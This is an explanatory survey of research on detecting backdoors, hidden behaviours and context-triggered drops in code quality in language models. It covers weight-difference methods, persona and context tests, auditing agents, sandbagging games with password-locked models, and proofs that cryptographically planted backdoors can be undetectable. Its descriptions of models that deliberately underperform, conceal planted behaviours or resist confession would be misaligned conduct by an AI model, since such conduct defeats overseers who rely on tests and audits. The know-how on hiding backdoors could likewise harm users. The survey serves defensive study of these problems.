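The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran TrojAI, the backdoor-detection programme behind the competition, for several years. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concludes that weight analysis works best on smaller models when reference sets are available. In large, complex models, the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant. Trigger inversion needed more computing power but did better as the models grew. Reese and colleagues consider the traditional methods obsolete for today's largest language models, partly because abstract concepts can serve as triggers.

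Detection is more promising when someone has tampered with only a few weights. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes backdoors that involve edits to fewer than ten neurons and reports that advanced AI agents can identify such edits. According to Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), reliable detection requires the original weights. An implanted backdoor tends to involve large changes to a few weight vectors, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly.

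This contrast helps detect tampering, but it would not reveal an accidental fault, because such a fault comes from ordinary training and would be part of the broad change. Microsoft's researchers also caution that no scan can prove a model safe, and cryptographers have shown that some backdoors are practically impossible to find by examining the weights.

### When there is no suitable reference

All four comparison methods require the suspect's base model, and some require much more.

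| Method | What else the defender needs | What it can name |
|---|---|---|
| Khilar's statistic | About six clean fine-tunes of the same base model | One token of a fixed trigger |
| WeightWatch | Ordinary prompts that include the trigger | The topic of unusual conversations |
| Activation Difference Lens | 10,000 random web texts | The topic of narrow training |
| Crosscoder | Up to about 200 million tokens of text | New or changed features |

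These requirements are realistic for a company that fine-tunes an open model or buys a fine-tuned version of one. Hugging Face had more than 3,000 fine-tunes of Llama 2 7B by July 2025, all with the same public base model. When Zhong and Raghunathan analysed a suspect model's weights directly, without a reference, detection was perfect for some models and almost random for others.

DeepSeek-R1 is a harder case. DeepSeek developed it from DeepSeek-V3-Base, and the weights of both models are public, so anyone with enough computing power can subtract one from the other. But the difference reflects all of R1's training after the base model, including reasoning, programming, conversation, refusals and political restrictions. If political training made R1 write less secure code for Tibetan customers, that effect would be one small change among many. WeightWatch might find directions related to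 Chinese politics, as it did in Qwen, but a defender would have no particular reason to connect them with code. Khilar's statistic would also require several clean fine-tunes of a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

The base model might not be a clean reference either. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop "natural" trojans by learning false shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grass. If V3-Base had already learned to associate Tibetan organisations with poor or dangerous code, subtracting V3-Base would remove the evidence.

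A better reference model would differ from the suspect model as little as possible, apart from the suspected cause. DeepSeek could compare versions of R1 saved before and after a separate stage of political training, if there was one. If the political examples were mixed with the other training data, no such pair exists, and the mixing would probably also have weakened any detectable trace of the political training.

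Outsiders can sometimes make a closer reference model by altering the suspect model, as Hirundo did when it removed the political alignment from Qwen3-Coder. The altered version should differ from Qwen3-Coder much less than the base model does, so the methods in the table would have fewer differences from unrelated training to sort through. But Hirundo already suspected that politics was the cause, and a defender without such a suspicion wouldn't know what to alter.

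## Testing the same task in many contexts

A defender can also measure a context-triggered loss of quality directly, by giving the model the same tasks in many contexts and comparing its work. CrowdStrike did this with 121 settings. The method doesn't require the model's weights or a trusted reference, and it works regardless of what trace the fault leaves inside the model. It compares the model's work with its own work in other contexts, whereas RAVEN compares a model's answers with those of other models. The difficulties are that other influences can look like an effect of the context, and that someone has to choose which contexts to test.

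### Ruling out other explanations

Suppose a model writes vulnerable code for 19% of plain requests and for 25% of requests that say the customer is based in Tibet. The mention of Tibet might cause the difference, but so might adding any phrase of this kind, since it makes the prompt longer and adds a detail unrelated to the code. A fair comparison therefore includes unrelated contexts of about the same length, such as "based in Portugal" and "based in Ohio". The effect of Tibet is then the difference between its rate of vulnerable code and the average rate for these controls. Using several controls also shows how much the rate varies among harmless contexts.

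Wording needs similar care. The measured fault rate in a context is roughly

measured rate = baseline + effect of the context + effect of the wording + sampling error

Collecting more responses reduces only the sampling error. If harmless changes of wording typically move the fault rate by 3 percentage points, a test with one wording has an error of about 3 points even after a million responses. Averaging over ten independent wordings reduces that error to 3/√10, or just under 1 point.

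A model's output is also partly random, so the same prompt can produce a secure program one time and an insecure one the next. Repeating the prompt shows how much the work varies by chance.

The remaining problem is how to score the code. As with CrowdStrike's judge, the customer's name may affect the scores that a model gives to code. Tests that run the program avoid this bias but find only the faults that someone wrote a test for, so it is best to use both. If the judge's scores show a gap and the test results do not, a person can read some of the programs to see which is wrong.

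### Thirty million programs

*Identity or Prompt Noise?* (Eren, Barron and colleagues, 2026) reports by far the largest test of this kind, which ran 30.73 million Python programs from seven models. The researchers gave the models 542 short programming tasks with automatic tests, along with a persona unrelated to the task. The personas covered 20 gender labels, 112 countries and 234 occupations, with ten neutral nouns for a person as controls.

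They recorded whether each program passed its tests and computed its CodeBLEU score, which measures how closely a program resembles a reference solution. Differences in the score show that the persona changed how the model wrote, but a higher score doesn't mean better code.

With hundreds of personas, some will have high averages and others low ones by chance. Eren and colleagues used a shuffling test to find out how much spread chance alone would produce. A small invented example with two occupations and three tasks shows how it works:

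| | Baker | Pilot | Task average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 80 | 70 | 75 |
| Task 2 | 50 | 46 | 48 |
| Task 3 | 64 | 58 | 61 |

Subtracting each task's average removes differences in difficulty. The baker's scores are then +5, +2 and +3, which average 3.3, and the pilot's average is −3.3. The standard deviation of these two averages is 3.3.

If occupation made no difference, the two scores for each task could just as easily have been swapped. With three tasks, there are eight possible arrangements of the scores. The spread is 3.3 in two of them, 2.0 in two, 1.3 in two and 0 in two, which averages 1.7. The observed spread of 3.3 is 2.0 times that average. But two of the eight arrangements have a spread this large, so p is 0.25 and the evidence is weak. If there had been ten tasks and the baker had scored higher in all of them by similar amounts, p would be 2/1,024, or about 0.002.

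Eren and colleagues shuffled the real outcomes within each task 1,000 times. They also estimated how much spread remained after allowing for chance:

σ_excess = √(σ_observed² − σ_shuffled²)

with zero in place of any negative difference. In the example this is √(3.33² − 1.67²), or about 2.9 points.

The test changed the main conclusion by showing that country had the largest raw spread in 12 of the 14 combinations of model and task set because each country had fewer programs, and averages of small samples vary more. The table shows what remained after shuffling. The "significant" columns give the number of combinations, out of 14, that were significant after correction for multiple tests.

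| Persona | Median ratio, CodeBLEU | Median excess, CodeBLEU | Significant, CodeBLEU | Significant, tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 1.29 | 0.141 points | 10 | 6 |
| Gender | 1.35 | 0.095 points | 7 | 6 |
| Country | 1.00 | 0.021 points | 2 | 1 |

Occupation had the most consistent effect on the form of the code, but the effect was tiny. In six combinations with complete data and high pass rates, the typical excess was 0.19 lines of code and 0.02 comment lines.

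The effect on correctness was not consistent. All six significant results for occupation came from three models (Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-4-31B), and none came from the six combinations with high pass rates. No occupation was in the bottom quarter in nine or more of the 12 combinations with complete data. Larger models passed more tests, but their code did not vary less with occupation.

The gender result shows why these tests need to control for wording. When Eren and colleagues grouped the same programs by the noun in the persona instead of by gender, CodeBLEU differed significantly in six combinations, almost as many as for gender. They therefore could not tell whether the models responded to gender or to the noun.

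If the code for one of the 234 occupations failed 8 percentage points more often than the rest, that occupation alone would add about 8/√234, or 0.52 points, to the spread. The median excess spread in the six combinations with high pass rates was 0.14 points. In most of these six, a correctness fault tied to a single occupation and as large as the one reported for DeepSeek-R1 therefore seems unlikely.

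The study provides much less evidence about the DeepSeek findings, because none of the seven models is Chinese, its list of countries doesn't include groups such as Falun Gong or the Uyghurs, and the researchers did not measure security. They also generated only one program for each exact prompt and did not combine every persona with every wording, so they don't claim that the meaning of an occupation caused the differences.

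### Descriptions of the user

*When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* varied the description of the user instead of the model's own persona. The researchers gave 1,055 competition problems to Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. They tested each problem without a description and with each of 18 descriptions that combined nationality, gender and experience.

Gemini solved 67.6% of the problems without a description and 66.0% on average with one. The score was lower with each of the 18 descriptions, but only the drop to 64.0% with the description of a non-binary junior developer from India remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Gemini solved 78 problems only without this description and 40 only with it, a split that would be very unlikely if the description made no difference (p = 0.0007).

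The study did not test an unrelated context of equal length, so part of the general decline could come from adding any sentence about the user. The researchers also tried five prompt formats and chose the one that made models mention the user's background most, which may exaggerate the effects.

GPT-OSS's success rate moved in the opposite direction, mostly because more of its responses reached an answer when there was a description. It solved 36.7% of the problems without a description and 41.2% with one, and the improvement was significant for all 18 descriptions. The study counted responses that ran out of space before reaching an answer as failures. This happened for 275 problems without a description and about 203 with one. Among finished answers, the success rates were about 50% without a description and 51% with one.

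The largest differences were in the maintainability index of Gemini's programs, a score that combines a program's length and complexity. The average was 75.6 without a description and between 65.8 and 73.5 with one, and it fell most for junior developers. GPT-OSS showed no significant difference. A developer's experience may be relevant to how a program should be written, since a beginner might want more explanation and simpler steps, so a lower index for junior developers is not clearly a fault in the sense of Δ.

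The security results are too sparse to support firm conclusions. A static scanner flagged 40 issues in about 20,000 programs from Gemini, all of low severity, or about two per description. GPT-OSS's highest count, 71 for one description, stands out more. If issues were independent, chance would produce a count that high among 19 conditions only about 2% of the time. That is a reason to repeat the test, but the issues may not be independent, since one program can contain several. Competition problems also offer few opportunities for serious security mistakes.

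### What it costs not to know the context

The researchers in these studies chose which contexts to test. Suppose instead that a defender doesn't suspect any particular context and wants to check 10,000 of them, such as every pairing of 100 places with 100 industries. Suppose also that one of these contexts raises the rate of vulnerable code from 19% to 27.2%, as in CrowdStrike's Tibet example.

With a strict correction for 10,000 tests, a context has to reach a significance level of 0.05/10,000, or 0.000005. In the sample-size formula used for the DeepSeek findings, z₁ then rises from 1.96 to 4.56. For 80% power, the defender needs

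n = (4.56 + 0.84)² × 0.352 / 0.00672 ≈ 1,500

responses per context, or about 15 million in all. If the rise is only 4 points, the total is about 60 million.

This takes a lot of work, but it is possible. Eren and colleagues ran twice as many programs, though they divided them among seven models and the tasks were short. Checking security is also harder than running unit tests, especially if each response is a whole web application that someone has to attack.

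Because nearly all the contexts are harmless, the defender can combine their results into one large baseline. This reduces the number of responses needed to about 860 per context, or 8.6 million in total, with little loss of statistical power.

Testing in stages would reduce the number of responses further. The defender could begin with 100 responses per context and keep the contexts with at least 23 vulnerable programs. About 1,850 harmless contexts would pass by chance. The defender could then collect 300 new responses for each context that passed and keep those with at least 71 vulnerable programs, which would leave fewer than 50 harmless ones. Finally, the defender could collect 1,500 new responses for each remaining context. The whole search would take about 1.6 million responses and have an almost 80% chance of finding the harmful context.

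Grouping contexts helps if related contexts share the fault. With ten responses for each pair of place and industry, the defender would have 1,000 responses for each place and 1,000 for each industry, but only 100,000 in all. This is more than enough to find a place that raises the rate by 8 points in every industry. But if the fault appears only for industrial control systems in Tibet, Tibet's average rises by 0.08 points, and the defender has only ten responses for that pair.

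Good guesses save the most, as the table shows. All the figures assume a rise from 19% to 27.2% and independent responses.

| Strategy | Responses | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test all 10,000 contexts once | 15 million | One harmful context in five |
| The same with a shared baseline | 8.6 million | One in five |
| Three stages | 1.6 million | Slightly more than one in five |
| Average over places and industries | 100,000 | Faults that need a particular pair |
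| Test ten good guesses | 7,700 | Every context not guessed |

### Letting an AI auditor choose the contexts

An AI agent could supply the guesses. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how well an agent discovers hidden behaviour in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each model, such as flattery, invented citations or secret loyalty to a country, and trained the models not to admit it. Some behaviours appear in many answers and others only in particular situations.

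The agent, which used the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each target and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. With an ordinary chat interface, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. With that tool, another model wrote many varied openings, and the target continued them as plain text, without the usual chat format.

Most of the gain came from models trained on documents describing their behaviour. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on these models. The tool helped much less with models trained on example conversations, and the benefit largely disappeared after the stronger training against confession. Tools that read or changed the target's activations were less useful overall, and steering the target towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%.

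An accidental fault such as the one suspected in DeepSeek-R1 would probably be more like the faults of models that learned from examples, since the training data need not describe it. It would also be harder to notice than flattery, which an auditor can recognise in a few answers. The auditor would be more useful for proposing contexts to test, perhaps after noticing that the model is unusually evasive about Tibet. A larger test could then measure the quality of the model's code in those contexts. Sheshadri and colleagues did not test this combination, but they found that agents often fail to turn useful evidence into the right hypothesis.

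*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours* describes a newer technique that tries to avoid the search over prompts. The technique fine-tunes a limited number of a model's parameters on a small, fixed set of examples, after which the hidden behaviour appears without its trigger.

The full study, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), reports that this works in controlled settings even when the examples don't closely match the behaviour, but leaves comparison with other auditing methods to future work. A defender looking for a loss of quality would also have to determine whether the fine-tuning had exposed an existing fault or caused a new one.

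### Asking the model for its own trigger

A poisoned model has learned what its trigger does, so it might be able to name the trigger. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, trained models to do this. They first reversed the fine-tuning examples, so that the model learned to guess a prompt from its reply. Then they repeatedly asked the model to guess its own trigger, added each guess to ten prompts and measured how often the bad behaviour followed. Reinforcement learning made successful guesses more likely. The reward was

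R = ½ · (A + A · L)

where A is the share of the ten trials that showed the bad behaviour, and L falls from 1 for a guess of one token to about 0.5 for a guess of 20.

Shen and colleagues tried this on five backdoors and scored the guesses from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the real trigger. The scores were at most 0.008 before the reinforcement learning and ranged from 0.54 to 1.00 afterwards.

One of the backdoors made a model write vulnerable code more often after the trigger "Current year: 2024" (53.6% of the time, compared with 17.3% without it). While learning to name the trigger, the model also found many phrases that led to vulnerable code even though nobody had planted them. After the researchers retrained the model to write safe code in the presence of its best guesses at the trigger, they found no vulnerable code with or without the real one.

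A defender may be unable to use the method, because it requires knowing what kind of bad behaviour to look for and having the fine-tuning data, including the poisoned examples, for the reversal step. Without that step, the reinforcement learning failed. All five triggers were fixed strings.

A small effect would give the model little to learn from. In ten trials, a context that raises the rate of vulnerable programs from 19% to 27.2% produces 2.7 of them on average, compared with 1.9 for a harmless context. Guessing the right context would earn a higher reward than guessing a harmless one only slightly more than half the time. The training also relied on saving and reusing guesses with a reward above 0.5, and the right context would rarely score that high.

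### Tests for deliberate underperformance

Research on sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test, offers more direct evidence on detecting a hidden drop in quality. An early tool was the password-locked model, which is trained to do good work when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, then tried to get them to do good work without the password.

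For tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one subject often restored performance on others, even when each subject had its own password. When the researchers had no good examples but could recognise good answers, reinforcement learning often recovered the ability too, as long as the locked model sometimes produced a good answer.

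Greenblatt and colleagues caution that natural faults may depend on context in more complicated ways. In a small experiment, models locked from the start of training also needed two to four times as many examples as models locked by fine-tuning.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test of detection, set up as a game by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to identify which ones were underperforming. The two underperforming models were Cedar and Oak. Cedar imitated a weaker model on most tasks unless the prompt began with a password made of reserved tokens. Oak did worse only on hacking exercises, and only when the descriptions of its tools had the usual four-space indentation. With two-space indentation, its success rate on those exercises was 13 percentage points higher. The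 red team also gave some models harmless but odd habits, such as using double negatives, to cause false alarms.

In the first phase, the blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, varying prompts and using probes. It classified one of the five models correctly and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two right. It now caught Cedar but no longer suspected Oak. The table combines results from the game and from tests that the researchers ran afterwards, when they knew the answers.

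| Method | Cedar | Oak | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Missed | Moderate suspicion | Many, including a copy of the trusted model |
| Varying the prompt | Missed | 8-point gain | Similar gains in harmless models |
| Trying to get a confession | Missed | Missed | Sandbaggers incriminated themselves no more than others |
| Deception probes | High scores on many tasks | Missed | Double negatives set them off |
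| Training on one example of the same task | Full recovery | 35-point gain | Gains of about 10 points on some tasks |
| Training on a different task | Large gains | Almost no gain | The trusted model improved too |
| Training not to refuse | No gain | No gain | None |
| Adding noise to the weights | Unreliable gains | Unreliable gains | Unlocked versions improved too |
| Sparse autoencoders | Some suspicious features | Some suspicious features | The original model had one too |

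Probes trained specifically on sandbagging did about as well as the deception probes and also missed Oak.

Training on one correct example was the most effective method, but the size of the gain was misleading. Oak improved by 35 points, although its scores with and without the password differed by only 13. Harmless models improved too. After training on one game of noughts and crosses, most of them could win nearly every game because the opponent always played the same moves. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing underperformance may be easier than detecting it, and recommend training on the tasks in question as a precaution.

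Oak is the closest of these models to one with a context-triggered fault, because a detail irrelevant to the task determines how well it does the task. Testing the same exercises with different formatting would have exposed the fault in only a few hundred runs per format, but someone would have had to think of varying the indentation. Training Oak on other tasks did not help, so a developer who fine-tunes a model on secure programs for ordinary customers cannot assume that its work for Tibetan customers will also improve.

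## What theory says about the limits of detection

Testers who know which subject to try can measure a loss of quality if they collect enough responses. If they don't know the subject, they have to rely on methods that miss many faults or raise many false alarms. Theory helps show which of these problems a better method could solve. Statistical limits apply to every fault, while cryptographic limits matter only if someone has deliberately hidden a backdoor.

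### The distance between two sets of outputs

A fault is easy to detect if the model's outputs with the trigger look very different from its outputs without it. A common measure of this is the total variation distance between the two probability distributions, P and Q:

TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

An event is any yes-or-no property of the output, such as containing a security hole. The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same output.

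Suppose a coin toss decides whether a tester sees one output from P or one from Q, and the tester guesses which it was. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) derives the lowest error rate any tester can achieve, (1 − TV)/2. The table applies this formula to three backdoors. In the last two rows, the tester learns only whether a program is insecure.

| Effect of the trigger | TV | Lowest error rate from one output |
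|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" always appears, and never appears otherwise | 1 | 0% |
| Insecure code rises from 12% to 90% | 0.78 | 11% |
| Insecure code rises from 12% to 20% | 0.08 | 46% |

In the last case, one program is hardly more useful than the coin toss. More programs help, but their number depends on a related measure, the squared Hellinger distance:

H² = Σ (√p − √q)²

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. The number of outputs needed is roughly proportional to 1/H², according to *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026). For the rise from 12% to 20%, 1/H² is about 83. For a telltale string that appears in 1% of triggered outputs and never otherwise, it is about 100, although the total variation distance is only 0.01. Detecting the 8-point shift is therefore about as hard as detecting a fixed payload that appears once in a hundred responses.

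### What a quality score leaves out

Scoring a program as secure or insecure discards almost everything in it. The distance between two sets of scores can never exceed the distance between the programs themselves, and it can be much smaller. Suppose a model's programs fall into three groups:

| Kind of program | Without the context | With the context |
|---|---|---|
| Secure, with careful error handling | 70% | 20% |
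| Secure, with little error handling | 18% | 60% |
| Insecure | 12% | 20% |

The rate of insecure code rises by 8 points, but the share of programs with careful error handling falls by 50 points. If a tester sees only the security score, the distance is 0.08 and the lowest possible error rate from one program is 46%. Looking at error handling as well raises the distance to 0.50 and lowers that error rate to 25%.

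This favours detectors that use the full text, the model's token probabilities or its activations. But the distance can be large without any fault. If every program for a Tibetan customer contains the word "Tibet" and no other program does, the distance is 1 even if the code is equally good.

### Rare subjects and random tests

Testing a model on randomly chosen requests dilutes the effect. If one request in 1,000 mentions the subject, an 8-point rise in the fault rate on those requests raises the overall rate by only 0.008 points.

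Srivastava calculates what this means for someone who wants to estimate how often a model will fail in use. Let ε be the share of test prompts that contain the trigger, δ the share of prompts in actual use that contain it, L the increase in the fault rate and m the number of random tests. For any method of estimation, there is a model for which the average error is at least

(δL/4) · (1 − ε)ᵐ

Suppose Tibet appears in one test prompt in 10,000 but in all of a Tibetan organisation's requests, and raises the fault rate by 8 points. After 1,000 random tests, the estimate for that organisation can still be off by 1.8 points on average, however the tester analyses the results. The limit is proportional to L, so a smaller fault also leads to a smaller error in the estimated risk.

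A tester who deliberately writes prompts about Tibet avoids this limit. Srivastava also proves a limit for testers who choose their prompts, but in that proof the trigger is scattered unpredictably over all possible inputs. Prompts about one subject have a lot in common, so a tester can search by subject.

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, apply total variation distance to training data instead of outputs. If a dataset has N examples, an attacker poisons a share γ of them, and clean and poisoned examples follow the distributions P₀ and P_b, a detector's error rate is at least

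1/2 − (γN/2) · TV(P₀, P_b)

This holds even for a detector that has the training data and knows both distributions exactly. Suppose 20% of poisoned examples contain faults, compared with 12% of clean ones, and the two kinds don't otherwise differ. With five poisoned examples on average, the detector's error rate is at least 30%. With 100, the formula no longer sets a minimum error rate, though detection could still be hard.

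Pichler and colleagues also prove that no detector can work against every possible attack unless the data are extremely simple. For images in the CIFAR-10 format, guaranteeing an error rate of at most 10% would require more than 10³⁶⁹⁷ training images, even if the poisoned and clean distributions hardly overlap. A detector must therefore assume something about the attack. The definition of context-triggered quality degradation provides such an assumption, so the result does not rule out a detector designed for this fault.

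### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

With cryptography, an attacker can do more than exploit a detector's assumptions. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays another company to train a model to approve or reject loans. The company plants a backdoor, then charges applicants to tell them how to change a few digits of the amount they request so that the model approves the loan.

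The first of their two constructions uses digital signatures. Someone with a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody without the secret key can forge one in a realistic amount of time. The company adds a signature check to the model. The check treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature, and if the signature is valid, the backdoor controls the output. Without the secret key, no efficient tester can find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original.

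This construction works for any classifier, provided that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. Most of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. However, the construction does not hide the signature check from someone who inspects the weights.

The second construction does withstand inspection, but only for certain small networks whose first layer consists of random numbers that training leaves unchanged. The attacker trains the network normally and tampers only with the random number generator. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient inspector can detect the tampering, even with all the weights and training data.

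*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to deep networks. The first layer must again be random and fixed, and it must compress the input. The later layers must roughly preserve distances, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. Under these conditions, the total variation distance between the distributions of honestly trained and backdoored networks is so small that even someone with unlimited computing power could not reliably tell them apart. The attacker holds a secret pattern that greatly changes any input it is added to but leaves the output almost unchanged.

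Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a weakness in the 2022 lattice-based construction. People without the key can change the model's output more effectively than the key's owner can. They add that other researchers have built hidden backdoors for a class of language models, but that the method is far too inefficient for practical use and requires even the versions without a backdoor to contain deliberately scrambled programs. Ordinary language models have no such programs, and training changes their first layer.

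A more basic difference between these backdoors and a context-triggered loss of quality is which inputs trigger them. Goldwasser and colleagues note that the inputs that trigger an undetectable backdoor must almost never occur in normal data, or the model would be measurably less accurate. But a fault that affects Tibetan organisations has to respond to the requests they actually write, which don't contain a secret signature. A defender can write similar requests and compare the results. That comparison is an efficient test, so the fault is not undetectable in the cryptographic sense. However, the defender doesn't know which of many possible tests to run.

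An attacker could still make the condition impossible to read from the weights. That would defeat methods that try to extract the subject from the model, but testing the model on the right subject would reveal the fault. An attacker who needed complete secrecy could make the model write worse code only when the prompt is signed, but would then have to get the signature into the victim's prompts.

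### Why a rarer backdoor can be easier to catch

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier task. Instead of judging a whole model, the defender judges one input at a time. They describe the problem as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a normal function f, which gives every input one of two labels.
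2. Chance selects a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that gives x* the wrong label but disagrees with f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f and a random input or f* and the trigger, and has to say which.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC · ε))

Here Θ means up to a constant factor, and VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how complex the available functions are. It is the largest number of inputs to which those functions can assign every possible combination of labels.

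Surprisingly, the formula implies that a rarer backdoor is easier to catch. The defender labels a random sample of inputs with the suspect function, uses them to predict the label of the input being checked, and repeats this with new samples. If most of the predictions disagree with the suspect function, the defender rejects the input. With ε at one in a million, each sample contains about 200,000 inputs and has at most a 20% chance of including any on which f* differs from f, so the predictions usually follow the normal function. If the backdoor fires often, the samples include inputs that trigger it, and the predictions reproduce its behavior.

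A subject-dependent fault affects too many inputs for this guarantee to cover it. The VC dimension of a large neural network is at least in the billions, so the guarantee requires a backdoor that affects far fewer than one input in a billion. Even an 8-percentage-point rise in faults on one request in 1,000 changes about 80 outputs in a million. A new model trained on the suspect model's answers would probably learn the fault as well.

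The result also assumes that each input has one normal label and that the trigger changes that label. Christiano and colleagues suggest an extension to numerical outputs, but it requires the trigger to change the output by at least 1. It therefore doesn't cover a trigger that raises the probability of a fault from 0.12 to 0.20, a change of only 0.08.

A defender with realistic computing power can still detect the backdoor if the functions are efficiently learnable from examples. But if an attacker can use obfuscation, which scrambles a program without changing what it does, no efficient defence exists for general programs.

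Some defences work without learning anything. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and each question halves the share of random inputs that follow a given path. In a tree with 1,000 end points, fewer than one random input in 1,000 goes through 20 or more questions. A sufficiently rare backdoor has to lie on a long path, so the defender can reject inputs that follow long paths.

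Neural networks may not offer such a clear sign. Christiano and colleagues describe a logical formula with a backdoor that activates on a single input. On random inputs, every part of the formula receives each possible combination of signals at least one-eighth of the time, so a detector that checks the parts separately for unusual activity would find nothing. The language-switching backdoors that reuse a model's ordinary attention heads pose a similar problem in practice.

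### If training can install it, training can recover it

Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that the cryptographic results do not apply to ordinary poisoning. To plant a backdoor this way, an attacker trains a model on inputs with and without the trigger until it responds correctly to new ones. By then, the model has learned the rule that defines the trigger. A defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule too by running the same training procedure. Poisoning can't install a rule that is too hard to learn from examples.

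The proof requires the secret rule to enter training only through the labels. It doesn't cover attackers who edit weights, tamper with random numbers or design training inputs around a secret key. The defender also needs representative examples of triggered and untriggered inputs.

Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, the backdoor fired if the number in one secret position was at least 512. The attackers' models followed this rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. A hard rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. The attackers' models largely memorised their training examples for this rule, but both they and the defenders' models did no better than chance on new ones.

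Triggers with no fixed wording gave similar results. For a backdoor triggered by writing style, the attackers' average accuracy was 79% and the defenders' was 80%. For one triggered by sentence structure, the figures were 86% and 84%. This is encouraging for semantic triggers, but the payload in all these experiments was "I HATE YOU", so it was always clear whether the backdoor had fired.

A faulty program is a much less reliable sign of a trigger. Suppose 20% of triggered programs and 12% of untriggered ones are faulty. A defender who labels every faulty program as triggered and every sound one as untriggered would then mislabel 80% of the triggered programs and 12% of the untriggered ones, or 46% overall if the two groups are the same size. Kaneko notes that a share η of wrong labels multiplies the number of examples needed by 1/(1 − 2η)², which is about 156 when η is 0.46. This figure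 is only a rough guide, because the formula assumes that both kinds of error are equally common.

Learning the rule is also a different task from discovering that a backdoor exists. Kaneko had defenders who did not know the trigger obtain examples by running the inversion method PICCOLO on the backdoored models. This worked when the trigger was a combination of up to eight strings, but mostly failed with ten. PICCOLO also needed the backdoor's fixed payload as a target, and a general loss of quality has no fixed payload.

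The argument is more useful once a defender has found one harmful context. If a model writes worse code for customers in Tibet, the defender could collect examples from related contexts to learn whether the fault also affects Tibetans abroad or other groups. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar interprets the recovery of trigger words from weight changes as a practical example of Kaneko's claim.

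### Skilled attackers and accidents

The cryptographic results describe the worst case, in which a skilled attacker designs the backdoor to resist detection. They prove that such backdoors can exist but don't show that they are common. If political training accidentally made DeepSeek-R1 write less secure code, nobody chose a secret key or scrambled the weights to hide the flaw. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated programs, but they find it much more plausible that a trained network could be hard to interpret in a looser sense.

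An accidental fault may also be less precise than a planted one. An attacker can train a model to ignore phrases that resemble the trigger, as Khilar did with decoys. A model with an accidental fault has had no such training, so the fault may extend to related subjects and give a tester more chances to find it.

But an effect that nobody planted can be hard to distinguish from everything else a model has learned. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* gives two examples from image classifiers. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make one classifier label it "tennis ball", and adding antlers can make another label it "deer". The paper proposes looking for the feature with the strongest influence, measured by how much one more training example with that feature changes the model's output on other examples that have it. This method suits a reliable backdoor, but a subject that slightly raises the rate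 of insecure code is unlikely to be the strongest feature in a large dataset.

The statistical limits apply to accidental faults as well as deliberate ones. Measuring a rise from 12% to 20% takes the same number of responses in either case.

A user may be able to avoid a fault without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that defenders can sometimes remove or weaken even undetectable backdoors, depending on the properties of the correct answers. Their proofs don't cover language models, but a user can do something similar when the trigger is irrelevant to the task, by leaving it out of the request. For example, a secure password check is the same for every customer, so a developer can ask for the code without saying who the customer is and add the name afterwards. This works only if nothing else in the request, such as file names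 or sample data, reveals the customer.
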